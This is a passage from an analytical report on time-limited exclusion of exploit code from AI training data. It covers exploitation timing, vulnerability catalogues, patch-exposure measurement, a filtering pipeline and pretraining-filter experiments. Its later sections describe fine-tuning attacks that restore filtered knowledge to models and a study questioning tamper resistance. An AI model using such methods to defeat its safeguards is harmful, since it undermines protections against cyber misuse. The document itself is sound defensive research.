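Lbath and colleagues avoided much of this bias by giving every flaw the same time to appear in CISA's catalogue. They counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record, and used only records with at least 104 days of follow-up. From 2022 to 2026, the yearly median delay from record to listing ranged from 2 to 5 days, and CISA listed 24 to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the record, with no trend in either figure.

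Public exploit code did not appear sooner either. It came a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* put a similar interval at 610 days, so the result must depend heavily on the choice of code archives and cut-off dates.

Rapid7's latest median of 5.0 days is within the range that Lbath and colleagues found. Its earlier median of 8.5 days may be higher because Rapid7 did not discard late listings. Keeping them would also explain why its mean moved so much more than its median, since one listing three years late adds about 11 days to the mean of 100 flaws.

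The 90-day limit hides any change in attacks that begin later. Listing dates also cannot reveal very fast attacks. If attackers went from taking three days to three hours while CISA still needed several days to confirm an attack, the median would hardly change. The data on attacks cover records published up to mid-July 2026, so they could not show a change that began in the autumn. Lbath and colleagues note that defenders may have coped with more flaws at an unchanged pace, or that attackers may not yet use AI systems at scale or in ways that the catalogues record.

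VulnCheck measures from the CVE record to the earliest evidence of an attack. Its 2026 figures cover 495 flaws that it added to its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, however old the flaws were:

| Time from CVE record to first evidence of attack | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 31.5% |
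| 1 to 2 years | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 11.1% |

The share exploited by the day of publication was down from 28.9% in 2025. But the median also fell, from 120 days to 80, so attacks sped up by one measure. For both to fall, more of the flaws must have had their first attack in the weeks and months after publication. Growth in the number of new CVE records, which rose by 45% in half a year, could explain this without any change in attackers' habits, because when many more flaws are recent, more of the newly exploited ones will be recent too. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, in line with VulnCheck's counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

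VulnCheck's catalogue is also one of the main sources of the Zero Day Clock, which reports that attackers exploited 54% of its 2025 flaws by the day of publication. The two figures differ widely partly because VulnCheck groups flaws by when evidence of an attack arrived, while the Clock groups them by CVE year. A 2022 flaw that attackers first exploited in 2026 therefore counts towards 2026 in VulnCheck's figures and towards 2022 in the Clock's. The Clock's method makes exploitation look faster in the latest years, because slower attacks on those years' flaws have not happened yet.

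Even if attacks often begin at once, some begin much later. In VulnCheck's data, about 61% of the flaws had their first known attack more than a month after publication, and about 30% more than a year after. A three-month exclusion would therefore let exploit code for many of these flaws into the training data before anyone has seen an attack on them. Most owners may have patched by then, but the attacks will target those who have not.

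### The Kenna study of published code

The main evidence that published code matters comes from the seventh volume of Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*. It combines the patching records described earlier, from nearly 500 organisations and 13 million active machines, with attack records from several sources, including the security-device maker Fortinet. It covers almost 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups.

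These percentages imply that attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of those without. The study also found that exploited flaws with public code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as exploited flaws without it, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the activity ratio was nearly 30. The roughly one-third of exploited flaws that had public code accounted for about nine-tenths of the recorded activity.

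The study also found that attack activity came an average of 98 days earlier (median 90) when exploit code appeared before the patch rather than after it. The previous volume, which had less data, found a gap of 47 days. The gap widens as the study period lengthens, so the 98-day figure depends partly on how long that period was.

Kenna and Cyentia tested three explanations for this shift:

1. Early code might push owners to patch sooner. It did not. Owners took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose code came first and 53 days to fix the others.
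2. Early code might help defenders detect attacks that were happening anyway. Security devices recognise many attacks by *signatures*, patterns that match a known exploit. If attacks were already widespread, detections should jump as soon as a signature arrives. For 17% of the CVEs, someone did detect an attack on the first day, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all recorded activity. Signatures also arrived more slowly when code came before the patch.
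3. Early code might help attackers. The data were consistent with this, and Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute concluded that publishing code before a patch helps attackers more than defenders.

The study observed which flaws had exploit code rather than assigning code at random, so rejecting two explanations does not establish the third. Researchers like to write code for popular software with serious, easily exploited flaws, and attackers like the same targets. Some of the fifteenfold difference would therefore exist even if nobody published exploit code. Attacks already under way can also prompt researchers to publish code.

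Differences in detection may also inflate the ratio. A public exploit makes it easier to write a good signature, so devices may miss more attacks on flaws without public code. The signature test compared dates, so it cannot rule this out. Some of the recorded activity may come from legitimate testing tools, which also include public exploits.

The 98 days is probably also not a clean measure of the head start that exploit code gives attackers, because the study counted from the patch. Suppose attacks always begin 60 days after disclosure. If the patch comes out on the day of disclosure, attacks begin 60 days after the patch. If the patch takes 50 days, they begin only 10 days after it, and code is more likely to have been published before the patch. Attacks then seem to start 50 days sooner, even if the code made no difference. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it would shift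 the timeline by a roughly constant amount and the observed gap kept widening.

Mandiant's analysts, however, found no consistent correlation between when an exploit becomes public and when attackers first use the flaw, as Help Net Security reports. Yet Google Cloud, describing the work of the Mandiant team that monitors customers' networks, says the real surge in attacks comes after disclosure and the release of a proof of concept. Both can be true because the first attackers are often skilled enough to write their own exploit code, so its publication need not change when they start. Its publication does let people join in who could not have written it themselves.

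### The attacks that exclusion could prevent

Attackers cannot use what a model learned from exploit code until its developer has trained and released the model, and by then the earliest attacks are usually over. Whether exclusion is worthwhile therefore depends much more on how many attacks are still to come than on when the first one occurred.

In the Kenna data, attack activity was spread over the two years that the study followed, a pattern Kenna and Cyentia call a "slow burn". Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, quotes a similar finding by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure, and it becomes less useful as owners patch. This held even though attackers had first used most of 2023's top exploited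 flaws as zero-days.

One of the flaws Mandiant ranked as most frequently exploited in 2025 followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. At least two groups used it to attack Microsoft's SharePoint Server before the patch came out in late July, and at least three more joined afterward. The interval from patch to first attack is therefore negative, but delaying access to exploit code could still have affected the later groups.

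The pace of attacks also varied much less between vendors than the pace of patching did. Patching stayed ahead of attacks throughout the two years for Google and Microsoft products, but for only 3 of the 24 months for Siemens and WordPress. The length of an exclusion window should therefore depend mainly on how quickly owners patch the product.

### A copy in a model

Kenna and Cyentia compared what happens when exploit code is published with what happens when it isn't. Excluding code from training data changes much less, because the code stays on the public internet and in the attack tools that already include it. An attacker who can find and run the published exploit gains little from a model that has memorised it.

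A model could still help people who cannot use the code as published. It might explain the exploit, adapt it to another version of the software or repair it when it fails. It might do some of this without having seen the code in training, so including the code does harm only to the extent that it makes the model more helpful to these people.

Suppose N attacks on a flaw occur between the model's release and the end of the exclusion, and a fraction r of them would happen only because the model had learned the code. Exclusion then prevents r × N attacks. If publication caused the entire fifteenfold difference in the Kenna data, 14 of every 15 attacks on flaws with public code would depend on publication. That is a generous estimate of the effect of publishing code. The fraction r should be much smaller, because training a model on the code only adds another copy of something attackers can already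 download. Neither the Kenna study nor the timing data measures r.

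## Which public records could start and end an exclusion?

For every vulnerability, the rule needs a date to start keeping exploit code out of the training data and a date to stop. Several public records show that attackers are using a flaw, and any of them could supply the start date. Records of how many systems remain unpatched could supply the end date, but they are much scarcer.

### CISA's catalogue

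CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* lists three conditions for adding a flaw to the KEV catalogue. The flaw must have a CVE record, there must be reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and owners must be able to take some action, such as installing an update or disconnecting a product that will never get one. Attempted attacks count, even on a honeypot (a decoy computer), but scanning for vulnerable systems and publishing a proof of concept do not. SC Magazine reports that CISA adds flaws within 24 hours of receiving evidence of exploitation, but the evidence can take much longer to arrive.

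Each entry lists the flaw, the vendor, the product, the date CISA added it, the action owners should take and a deadline for US federal agencies. Another field shows whether CISA knows of ransomware gangs using the flaw. No field gives the patch date or the number of unpatched systems. The catalogue had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions between 1 January and 27 November, 45% more than in the same period of 2025.

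The deadlines now follow Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued on 10 June 2026. It replaced BOD 22-01, the 2021 directive that created the catalogue. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency of a patch on whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. Agencies get 3, 14 or 60 days, or can wait for the next scheduled upgrade if the risk is low, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. The seven deadlines pending in early December were all 3 or 14 days after the flaws were listed.

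These deadlines would make poor end dates for an exclusion. In the Qualys data, roughly 54% of cases were still open 13 days after CISA listed the flaw.

CISA removes a flaw from its catalogue when the evidence of exploitation proves too weak, not when owners have patched it. It removed five entries for this reason in October 2023 (CISA (2023)) and another that December (CISA (2023)). In June 2025 it withdrew a flaw in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, three weeks after listing it, because it had learned that nobody had exploited the flaw (CISA (2025)). Log4Shell would stay in the catalogue even if every owner patched it. The catalogue can therefore be used to start an exclusion but not to end one.

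CISA also edits entries without announcing the changes. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* shows that CISA added a flaw in Synology storage devices on 18 November 2026 and changed its ransomware field from "unknown" to "known" five days later. A developer that relies on the catalogue should save a copy on the day it admits or excludes a document, or it may be unable to explain the decision later.

### Other lists, and two estimates

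| Record | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's KEV catalogue | 1,814 flaws | Median of 2 to 5 days after the CVE record, among flaws listed within 90 days |
| VulnCheck's KEV list | 495 flaws added in the first half of 2026, compared with CISA's 146 | Often earlier than CISA |
| EU list of exploited flaws | 92 flaws, of which 20 are not in CISA's catalogue | Same day as CISA for most shared entries |
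| Cyber Resilience Act reports | Exploited flaws in products sold in the EU, once the manufacturer knows | 24 hours, but not public |
| EPSS | Nearly all published CVEs | New forecast every day |
| NIST's LEV | All CVEs with past EPSS scores | Builds up over months |

VulnCheck's list draws on decoy computers, records of internet scanning and vendors' advisories. ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* calls it broader and faster than CISA's. A basic version is free. VulnCheck's list is probably the better one for starting an exclusion, although the company can change its access terms at any time.

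The EU list is part of the vulnerability database run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and comes from Europe's network of national incident-response teams (CSIRTs). It is growing but still small. According to 0dayNews' *KEV catalog comparison*, the ENISA and CISA lists had 72 entries in common on 30 November 2026. ENISA listed 16 of them before CISA did and 56 on the same day as CISA. The shared entries aren't independent confirmations, because ENISA's records may carry over CISA's label.

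The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could produce a much more complete record. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the timetable: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to the national teams and ENISA, and the receiving team may delay passing them on in exceptional circumstances. Model developers cannot read the reports, but ENISA could give them the information they need by publishing only the CVE identifiers once patches are out.

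The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts attacks rather than recording them. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* describes the EPSS score as a modelled probability of exploitation within 30 days. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, updates the scores daily. Public exploit code is one of the model's inputs, so a score tends to rise when code appears, which is also when there is first something to exclude. Scores can also fall, but a low score doesn't show that a flaw has been patched. It means only that attacks are unlikely in the next month. Owners may have patched, or attackers may have lost interest in a flaw that is still open on most systems.

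In 2025 the US standards institute NIST proposed a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which uses past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw. If p₁ to pₙ are a flaw's scores at the start of successive 30-day periods, then

> LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A flaw with an EPSS score of 5% in each of 12 periods has an estimated 46% chance of having been exploited (1 − 0.95¹²). We can estimate how many flaws attackers have exploited by adding up these probabilities for all CVEs, then subtract the number of flaws on a KEV list to estimate how many the list misses. The formula treats the periods as independent and carries over any errors in EPSS, so it is more useful for judging a list than for deciding about one flaw. It also can't be used to end an exclusion, because the estimated probability that a flaw has already been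 exploited never falls as more periods pass.

### Measuring how many systems are still open

An end date based on exposure requires some measure of the share of targets that remain unpatched. Internet-wide scans are the most public source. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, scans the internet every day and publishes counts of machines that appear vulnerable to particular flaws. The company Censys sells similar data.

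Scans work best for firewalls, VPN gateways and other devices that must be reachable from the internet. They miss most laptops, office servers and factory equipment, which sit behind those firewalls. They also miss many flawed components, because a scan can find a web server without revealing that the application behind it contains Log4j. Scans that rely on version numbers can also count patched machines as vulnerable, because some Linux distributions fix a flaw without changing the version number.

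Calculating the share of systems still vulnerable also requires a count from the starting date. Suppose that 20,000 gateways are vulnerable on the day of the patch and 3,000 two months later, so 15% remain vulnerable. If the scanning organisation only develops a test for the flaw in the third week, when 12,000 gateways are still vulnerable, the same 3,000 would be recorded as 25%. If the exclusion ends when the share falls below 20%, the late first count would keep the exploit code out of the training data at two months, although the true share is already below the threshold.

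Companies such as Qualys and Tenable can inspect machines behind firewalls because customers let them install software or log in. Their data miss everyone who isn't a customer, as well as equipment that customers forgot to register. The data are also private. Qualys's published survival curves are yearly totals across the whole catalogue, and so is Abbasi's count of 63.7 million cases that customers closed in 2025 before CISA listed the flaw. To get the share of cases still open for one flaw on a given day, a model developer would need a contract with a scanning company, and outsiders could not check the result.

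Download counts cover only software, such as Log4j, that people fetch from public package registries. They leave out Windows, Cisco routers and anything else that a vendor distributes itself.

Vendors whose products update automatically may have the best figures on patching, since their servers can record which version each machine has. Google and Microsoft are two such vendors, and both also train language models. They could apply a measured threshold to their own products without buying data, although other developers could not.

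### Three designs, tested on a Windows flaw

A developer could end the exclusion a fixed time after the patch is released, or start it when a catalogue lists the vulnerability and end it a fixed time later. It could also base the exclusion on the measured share of targets that remain unpatched.

CVE-2026-33824, a flaw in the Windows service that sets up encrypted network connections, shows how much the choice of record matters. Its severity score is 9.8 out of 10. Microsoft patched it in its monthly release of 14 April 2026, and CISA listed it 126 days later, on 18 August, according to a bulletin from the security training organisation SANS.

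Suppose exploit code became public soon after the patch, both fixed periods are 180 days, and the exclusion threshold is 20%. There seems to be no published open share for this flaw, so this example uses two curves from the earlier section on patching. The share for Follina, another Windows flaw, fell to 20% after about 69 days. The average share for Microsoft products in the Kenna data would have reached 20% after about 229 days if owners kept patching at the same pace after day 180.

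| Design | Exclusion of CVE-2026-33824 | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay after the patch | Until 11 October 2026 | Patch date | Same delay for a browser and a router |
| Catalogue trigger with fixed expiry | 18 August 2026 to 14 February 2027 | KEV catalogue | Admits the code until CISA has evidence of an attack |
| Measured open share | Until about 22 June (Follina curve) or 29 November 2026 (Microsoft average) | Open share of each flaw on the decision date | Almost nobody publishes it |

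For developers whose decision date fell on one of three days in 2026, the designs would have led to these decisions:

| Decision date | Fixed delay | Catalogue trigger | Open share, Follina curve | Open share, Microsoft average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Exclude | Admit | Exclude | Exclude |
| 1 September | Exclude | Exclude | Admit | Exclude |
| 1 December | Admit | Exclude | Admit | Admit |

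The catalogue trigger works badly here because it admits the code in June, when many machines were probably still vulnerable, and excludes it in December, when both stand-in curves have fallen below the threshold. It works better when attackers strike before the patch and CISA lists the flaw the day the patch comes out. The exclusion then ends on the same day as under the fixed delay. In the count by Lbath and colleagues, roughly a quarter of the quicker listings came that early.

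The measured design is closest to the original rule, but its two possible end dates are more than five months apart. Without data on the specific flaw, it is effectively a fixed delay of uncertain length.

A fixed delay is cruder but needs only one date. A developer could set its length by type of product, perhaps three months for desktop software and a year or more for network equipment. The developer could also restart the delay whenever CISA lists the flaw. Restarting it would extend the exclusion for CVE-2026-33824 to 14 February 2027, 306 days after the patch. That is probably too long for a Windows flaw, but excluding the code for too long is safer than admitting it in June.

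### Code without a listing, and listings years late

Most flaws with public exploit code never enter a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. In the Kenna study, attackers had exploited about a fifth of the flaws with public code, so an exclusion triggered by attacks would not have covered the rest.

If an exclusion starts only when CISA lists a flaw in its catalogue, exploit code for unlisted flaws stays in the training data. For many flaws this does no harm, because attackers never use them and their code may still teach a model something useful. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use. If CISA lists a flaw a month after the data freeze, the developer cannot remove what the model learned from the code without further training. Waiting for a listing therefore fails for flaws that attackers exploit only later, which are the ones exclusion is supposed to help with. Starting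 the exclusion when the flaw becomes public avoids this problem, but it excludes a lot of harmless code for a few months.

A developer who wants to exclude less could use CISA's other data. Under BOD 26-04, CISA publishes its assessments of exploit automation and technical impact for every CVE, including those outside the catalogue. For unlisted flaws, the developer could exclude code only where an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control, which would keep code for many minor flaws in the training data.

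Some listings come years after the patch. On 3 February 2026, CISA (2026) listed a 2019 flaw in FreePBX, a telephone system, and a 2021 flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. Of the 324 flaws it added in 2026 up to 27 November, 42 (13%) had identifiers from 2023 or earlier, down from 22% in the same period of 2025. The oldest identifier dated from 2008. In October, ENISA added a flaw from 2015.

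A late listing shows that attackers still find unpatched targets, or are at least looking for them. But restarting the exclusion would achieve little if the exploit code has been public for years, because earlier models have probably already learned it, and nobody can recall the open-weight ones. If someone wrote the first good exploit only last month, exclusion could help as much as it would for a new flaw. A developer could separate these cases by restarting the exclusion only for code that appeared after its previous model's training data cutoff.

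### More than twice as many vulnerabilities

Lbath and colleagues report 89,749 new CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. October alone brought 16,949 records, or almost 550 a day, about four times January's 4,302. Six organisations that issue CVE records accounted for two-thirds of the increase over 2025: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft.

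CISA's catalogue grew much more slowly. For every 1,000 new CVE records, it added 5.4 flaws (of any age) in the first ten months of 2025 and 3.1 in the same months of 2026. Most of the extra records may describe flaws that don't interest attackers, or attackers and CISA may not have caught up yet. If they haven't, an exclusion triggered by a catalogue listing now misses more than it used to.

This growth affects the three designs very differently. In the 180 days to 27 November 2026, CISA added 201 flaws, few enough for one person to review. At October's pace, about 98,000 new CVE records would appear in 180 days. If 6.5% of them had public exploit code, as in the Kenna study, a fixed delay would apply to roughly 6,400 flaws at a time. A computer can easily track that many dates, but matching documents to the right flaws is harder.

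Nobody outside the scanning companies could measure the open share for each of those 6,400 flaws, and possibly the companies couldn't either. Looking only at severe flaws would not reduce the work much, because 56% of records were rated critical or high in July to October 2026, up from 46% in 2025. It is more realistic to measure the open share for a few hundred flaws in CISA's catalogue and use a fixed delay for everything else.

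Even the fixed delay causes problems when no patch exists. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported to them in bulk. If someone publishes exploit code for one of the unfixed flaws, the 180 days don't begin and the code stays excluded. Excluding it is right while people still use the software, since every copy is vulnerable. But many small projects have no active maintainer, and an AI developer would need some other way to decide when people have stopped using them.

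## How would exploit code be found and removed from training data?

An end date for each vulnerability is useful only if a developer can tell which documents it applies to. Training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents or more, and most published exploits do not name the flaw they attack.

### The pipeline

The developer collects documents and notes when it first saw each one. A detector picks out those that seem to contain exploit code, and a second program links each of them to the CVE records of the flaws it attacks. The developer then looks up whether those flaws still count as open, using a measured open share where one exists and a fixed delay elsewhere. In outline:

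```
for each document d:
    if the detector finds no exploit code in d:
        admit d and go to the next document
    V = vulnerabilities linked to d
    if V is empty:
        open = (days since d was first seen < default delay)
    else:
        open = (some v in V is still open on the decision date)
    if open: exclude d and keep it in storage
    else:    admit d
    log d's fingerprint, V, the status records used, the decision
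```

A document's fingerprint is a short string calculated from its text, so identical documents have identical fingerprints. When the developer prepares its next model, the developer runs the same loop over the new documents and those in storage.

The developer has to store the documents themselves, because links go dead. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,222 links in the US National Vulnerability Database to exploit pages on SecurityFocus, a site nobody maintains any more. But a store of attack code for unpatched systems is worth stealing, so the developer would have to guard it. *Deep Ignorance* kept its removed biology documents private as a precaution.

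### Finding exploit code

Filtering text on this scale is practical. To train a security model, *RedSage* (2026) used a filter to pick about 125 million cybersecurity documents from a web collection of roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist passed about 92% of pretraining documents without further review. All the filtering took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

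Exploit code is much rarer than cybersecurity text, so false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose that one document in 1,000 contains exploit code, and a detector catches 95% of those documents but also flags 1% of the others. In a million documents, it would flag 950 correctly and 9,990 wrongly. A second, more careful classifier could check the flagged documents. According to *on excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum post that proposes filtering out material on all CVEs, a suitable classifier should be easy to build from a small language model.

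Keyword rules would do badly. Dang and colleagues describe a GitHub project that searches the pages linked from CVE records for strings such as "PoC". It misses exploits described in other words and picks up pages that mention a proof of concept without publishing one. CVE numbers are also unreliable signs. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), a repository that mentions a CVE may contain an exploit, a scanner for the flaw, a tool that patches it, or no working code.

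Running the code would not settle whether it is an exploit. Dang and colleagues asked people with at least three years of security experience to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities from published reports. The participants reproduced 42 using only the reports.

Dang and colleagues collected 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 platforms, and 31.6% of them gave a web address, an input or a list of steps instead of code. The rule as stated covers only code, so it would leave these reports in the training data, although a model could learn much the same thing from them. A developer would probably want to extend the rule to cover them.

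### Linking code to a vulnerability

Only 18.5% of those reports carried a CVE number. The share for exploits may be higher, because more than half of the reports came from two bug trackers, Red Hat's and PHP's, where many entries may describe ordinary bugs. But even if none of the trackers' reports had a CVE number, the share among the remaining reports would be only 41%.

Some authors forget the CVE number or enter the wrong kind of identifier, and some flaws never get a CVE record. Other authors publish before the record exists. One report appeared on 22 February 2022, three months before the CVE record for its flaw, and nobody added the number afterwards. Missing numbers on new code are a serious weakness for a time limit, which is meant to exclude that code. The pipeline could look for other clues, such as the product's name and version, and apply the default delay if it finds none.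 A 180-day delay would have excluded the February report until 21 August, about three months after the CVE record appeared.

**Copies and forks.** Exploits spread through forks, which are copies of whole software projects that other people can change, and through repeated submissions to archives. Of the CVEs for which Dang and colleagues found any report, 48% had more than one. If a detector has a 95% chance of catching each copy, independently of the others, it will miss at least one of five copies 23% of the time and at least one of 20 copies 64% of the time.

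Copying also makes a file's date and origin unreliable. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, studied The Stack v2, a large public collection of source code for training language models. They compared its files' fingerprints with an index of nearly all public version histories. Even in the most thoroughly deduplicated edition, about 11% of files also existed in other projects. For 62% of these, the collection named a project other than the one where the file first appeared. About 10% of files had a newer version, and half of these updates were from June 2020 or earlier, although the collection dates from 2024.

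A pipeline that dated code by its project's creation date could admit a new exploit added to an old project. It is safer to use the AI developer's own record of when it first collected the text. The typical error would then be to exclude an old exploit for a few months because someone had uploaded a slightly altered copy.

Fingerprints match only identical files, so finding altered copies requires a looser comparison. *MiST* describes a filter built to keep test answers out of a security model's training data. Its developers removed some vulnerability records by CVE number and some code by the identifier of the change that fixed it, and logged every removal. They then discarded any training text that shared a run of 13 words with the tests. Together, these steps removed about 3.8% of the candidate texts. The same method could match known exploits, but common boilerplate code would cause false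 matches.

A blog post can explain an exploit in Chinese, or rewrite it in another programming language, without sharing 13 consecutive words with the original. *MiST* acknowledges that its filter can miss paraphrases. Images are even harder to catch. A text-only filter would have missed the redacted screenshot of a Log4Shell exploit that appeared on WeChat.

If an attack combines two flaws, the rule excludes its code until both have closed. That is reasonable for one program, but not for a large archive. Dang and colleagues counted 2,101 exploits in Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing security. The pipeline has to assess each file separately, because if it treated Metasploit as a single document, one new exploit would exclude all the others.

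The rule deliberately allows patches in the training data, even though a patch shows which lines were wrong. Jahanshahi and Mockus found 19,944 files in the deduplicated collection that someone had later changed to fix a known vulnerability, covering 6,947 CVEs. They could identify these fixes only because the programmers had mentioned a CVE number when making the change. The files are vulnerable software, not exploit code, so they would stay in the training data too. A model trained on both the vulnerable and fixed versions of a file can learn a lot about the flaw.

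Regression tests are harder to filter. Programmers often add one with a fix to make sure the flaw does not come back, and the test may contain an input that triggers it. Such a test works much like a proof of concept, even though nobody wrote it as an attack. Excluding all of these tests would remove good examples of secure programming, but admitting them would leave a gap in the filter. A compromise would be to exclude only tests that trigger a flaw severe enough to give an attacker control of the system.

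### What filtering has achieved in other fields

*Deep Ignorance*, the largest of the filtering experiments discussed here, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter used only the blocklist and removed 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models knew much less about the excluded topics, and on one type of test they did no better than chance. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not decline.

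The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

But filtering did not stop the models from using facts supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, made the models worse at using the abstracts. No combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied abstracts together. This matters for exploit code because a user can paste a published exploit or a patch into the prompt.

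*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) reports a smaller effect from an Anthropic experiment that filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25% fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's already small lead over guessing. Scores on tests of prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

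They also found it hard to choose a detector in advance. Of the six types they built, a large model that followed written instructions did best on artificial test documents. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used it to recheck what a smaller classifier had flagged. This combination slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge, while the smaller classifier worked better alone. The artificial documents may have been too unlike real ones. A developer should therefore test an exploit detector on real web pages, including scanners, patches and write-ups.

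Both experiments removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens also reduced ability in biology, a related subject, less than removing documents did.

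This method would suit a rule that keeps advisories and explanations. If a long article about a flaw includes one block of exploit code, the developer could hide the block and keep the rest. But when Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter cut-off can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also filters out more harmless text.

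### Whole fields and scattered exploits

All of these experiments removed most of a subject. Filters for biological models are similarly broad. For example, the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (such as animals and plants), according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). By contrast, the time-limited rule would remove code for perhaps several thousand recent flaws and keep code for tens of thousands of older ones, along with textbooks, advisories and patches.

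The older code would teach the model much of what the excluded code could. Dang and colleagues found that exploits for some common types of flaw are similar enough that general templates seem feasible. If a model has learned from hundreds of old exploits for one of these types, leaving out the newest will make little difference. Exclusion should matter more for flaws whose exploits depend on unusual details of one product, because older examples help less.

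*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. This favours the rule, because the details of a particular exploit are precise facts of this kind. However, a model also learns how to write exploits from ordinary programming and old security text. The rule would most likely produce a model that cannot recall a recent exploit but may still be able to write one from a good description.

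The resistance to fine-tuning is also less likely to carry over to exploit code. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing power was not the main obstacle. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the main obstacle might be good training data, which could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to collect. But an attacker who wants exploit code can download it from public archives.

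Researchers also disagree about why the filtered models resisted. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to rescale a model's parameters without changing its outputs. After this rescaling, an unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model regained the harmful knowledge more slowly than a filtered one. Missing information may therefore not fully explain the resistance.

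No published experiment seems to have filtered exploit code, or cybersecurity text in general, out of pretraining data to see what a model loses. *RedSage* and *MiST* added security text instead. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) mentions cyber misuse as a reason for the work but tested only medicine.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could take several hundred recent flaws with public exploit code, choose half at random, and train one model without the code for that half and another with all the code. Both models would see every advisory and patch. If the first model did worse only on the chosen half, the difference would measure what the exploit code itself contributes. The models would have to be fairly large, since small ones may be unable to write exploits at all.

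### Putting documents back

When an exclusion ends, the simplest option is to add the document to the next model's training data. A developer that wants to update an existing model can use *continued pretraining*, which resumes next-word training on new documents. It would mix the stored documents whose exclusions had ended with older text, train the model on the mixture, and then repeat at least some of the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It would also have to repeat its safety tests.

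*MiST* gives some idea of the computing power needed, since all its experiments ran on one machine with eight GPUs. Extra security training, followed by training on sample conversations, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average security score from 48.6 to 62.4. Its average on general tests rose from 82.5 to 84.5, although its score for following instructions fell from 90.0 to 88.4. These gains came from broad security material, so they don't show how well a model would learn a batch of restored exploits.

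*MiST* trained its model mostly on explanations, questions and paraphrases that another model had written from the original documents. It improved more than a comparison model trained on about twice as many tokens of raw security text. Restoring exploit files unchanged may therefore be an inefficient way to teach a model their contents.

The main known side effect is forgetting, because new training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. *Replay*, which mixes old text into the new, reduces this. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that a mixture with only 10% old data preserved a substantial amount of earlier knowledge. But *Replay on Demand* (2026) points out that replay protects only the subjects the old text covers. A developer that replayed only general web pages could weaken the model's programming ability without noticing.

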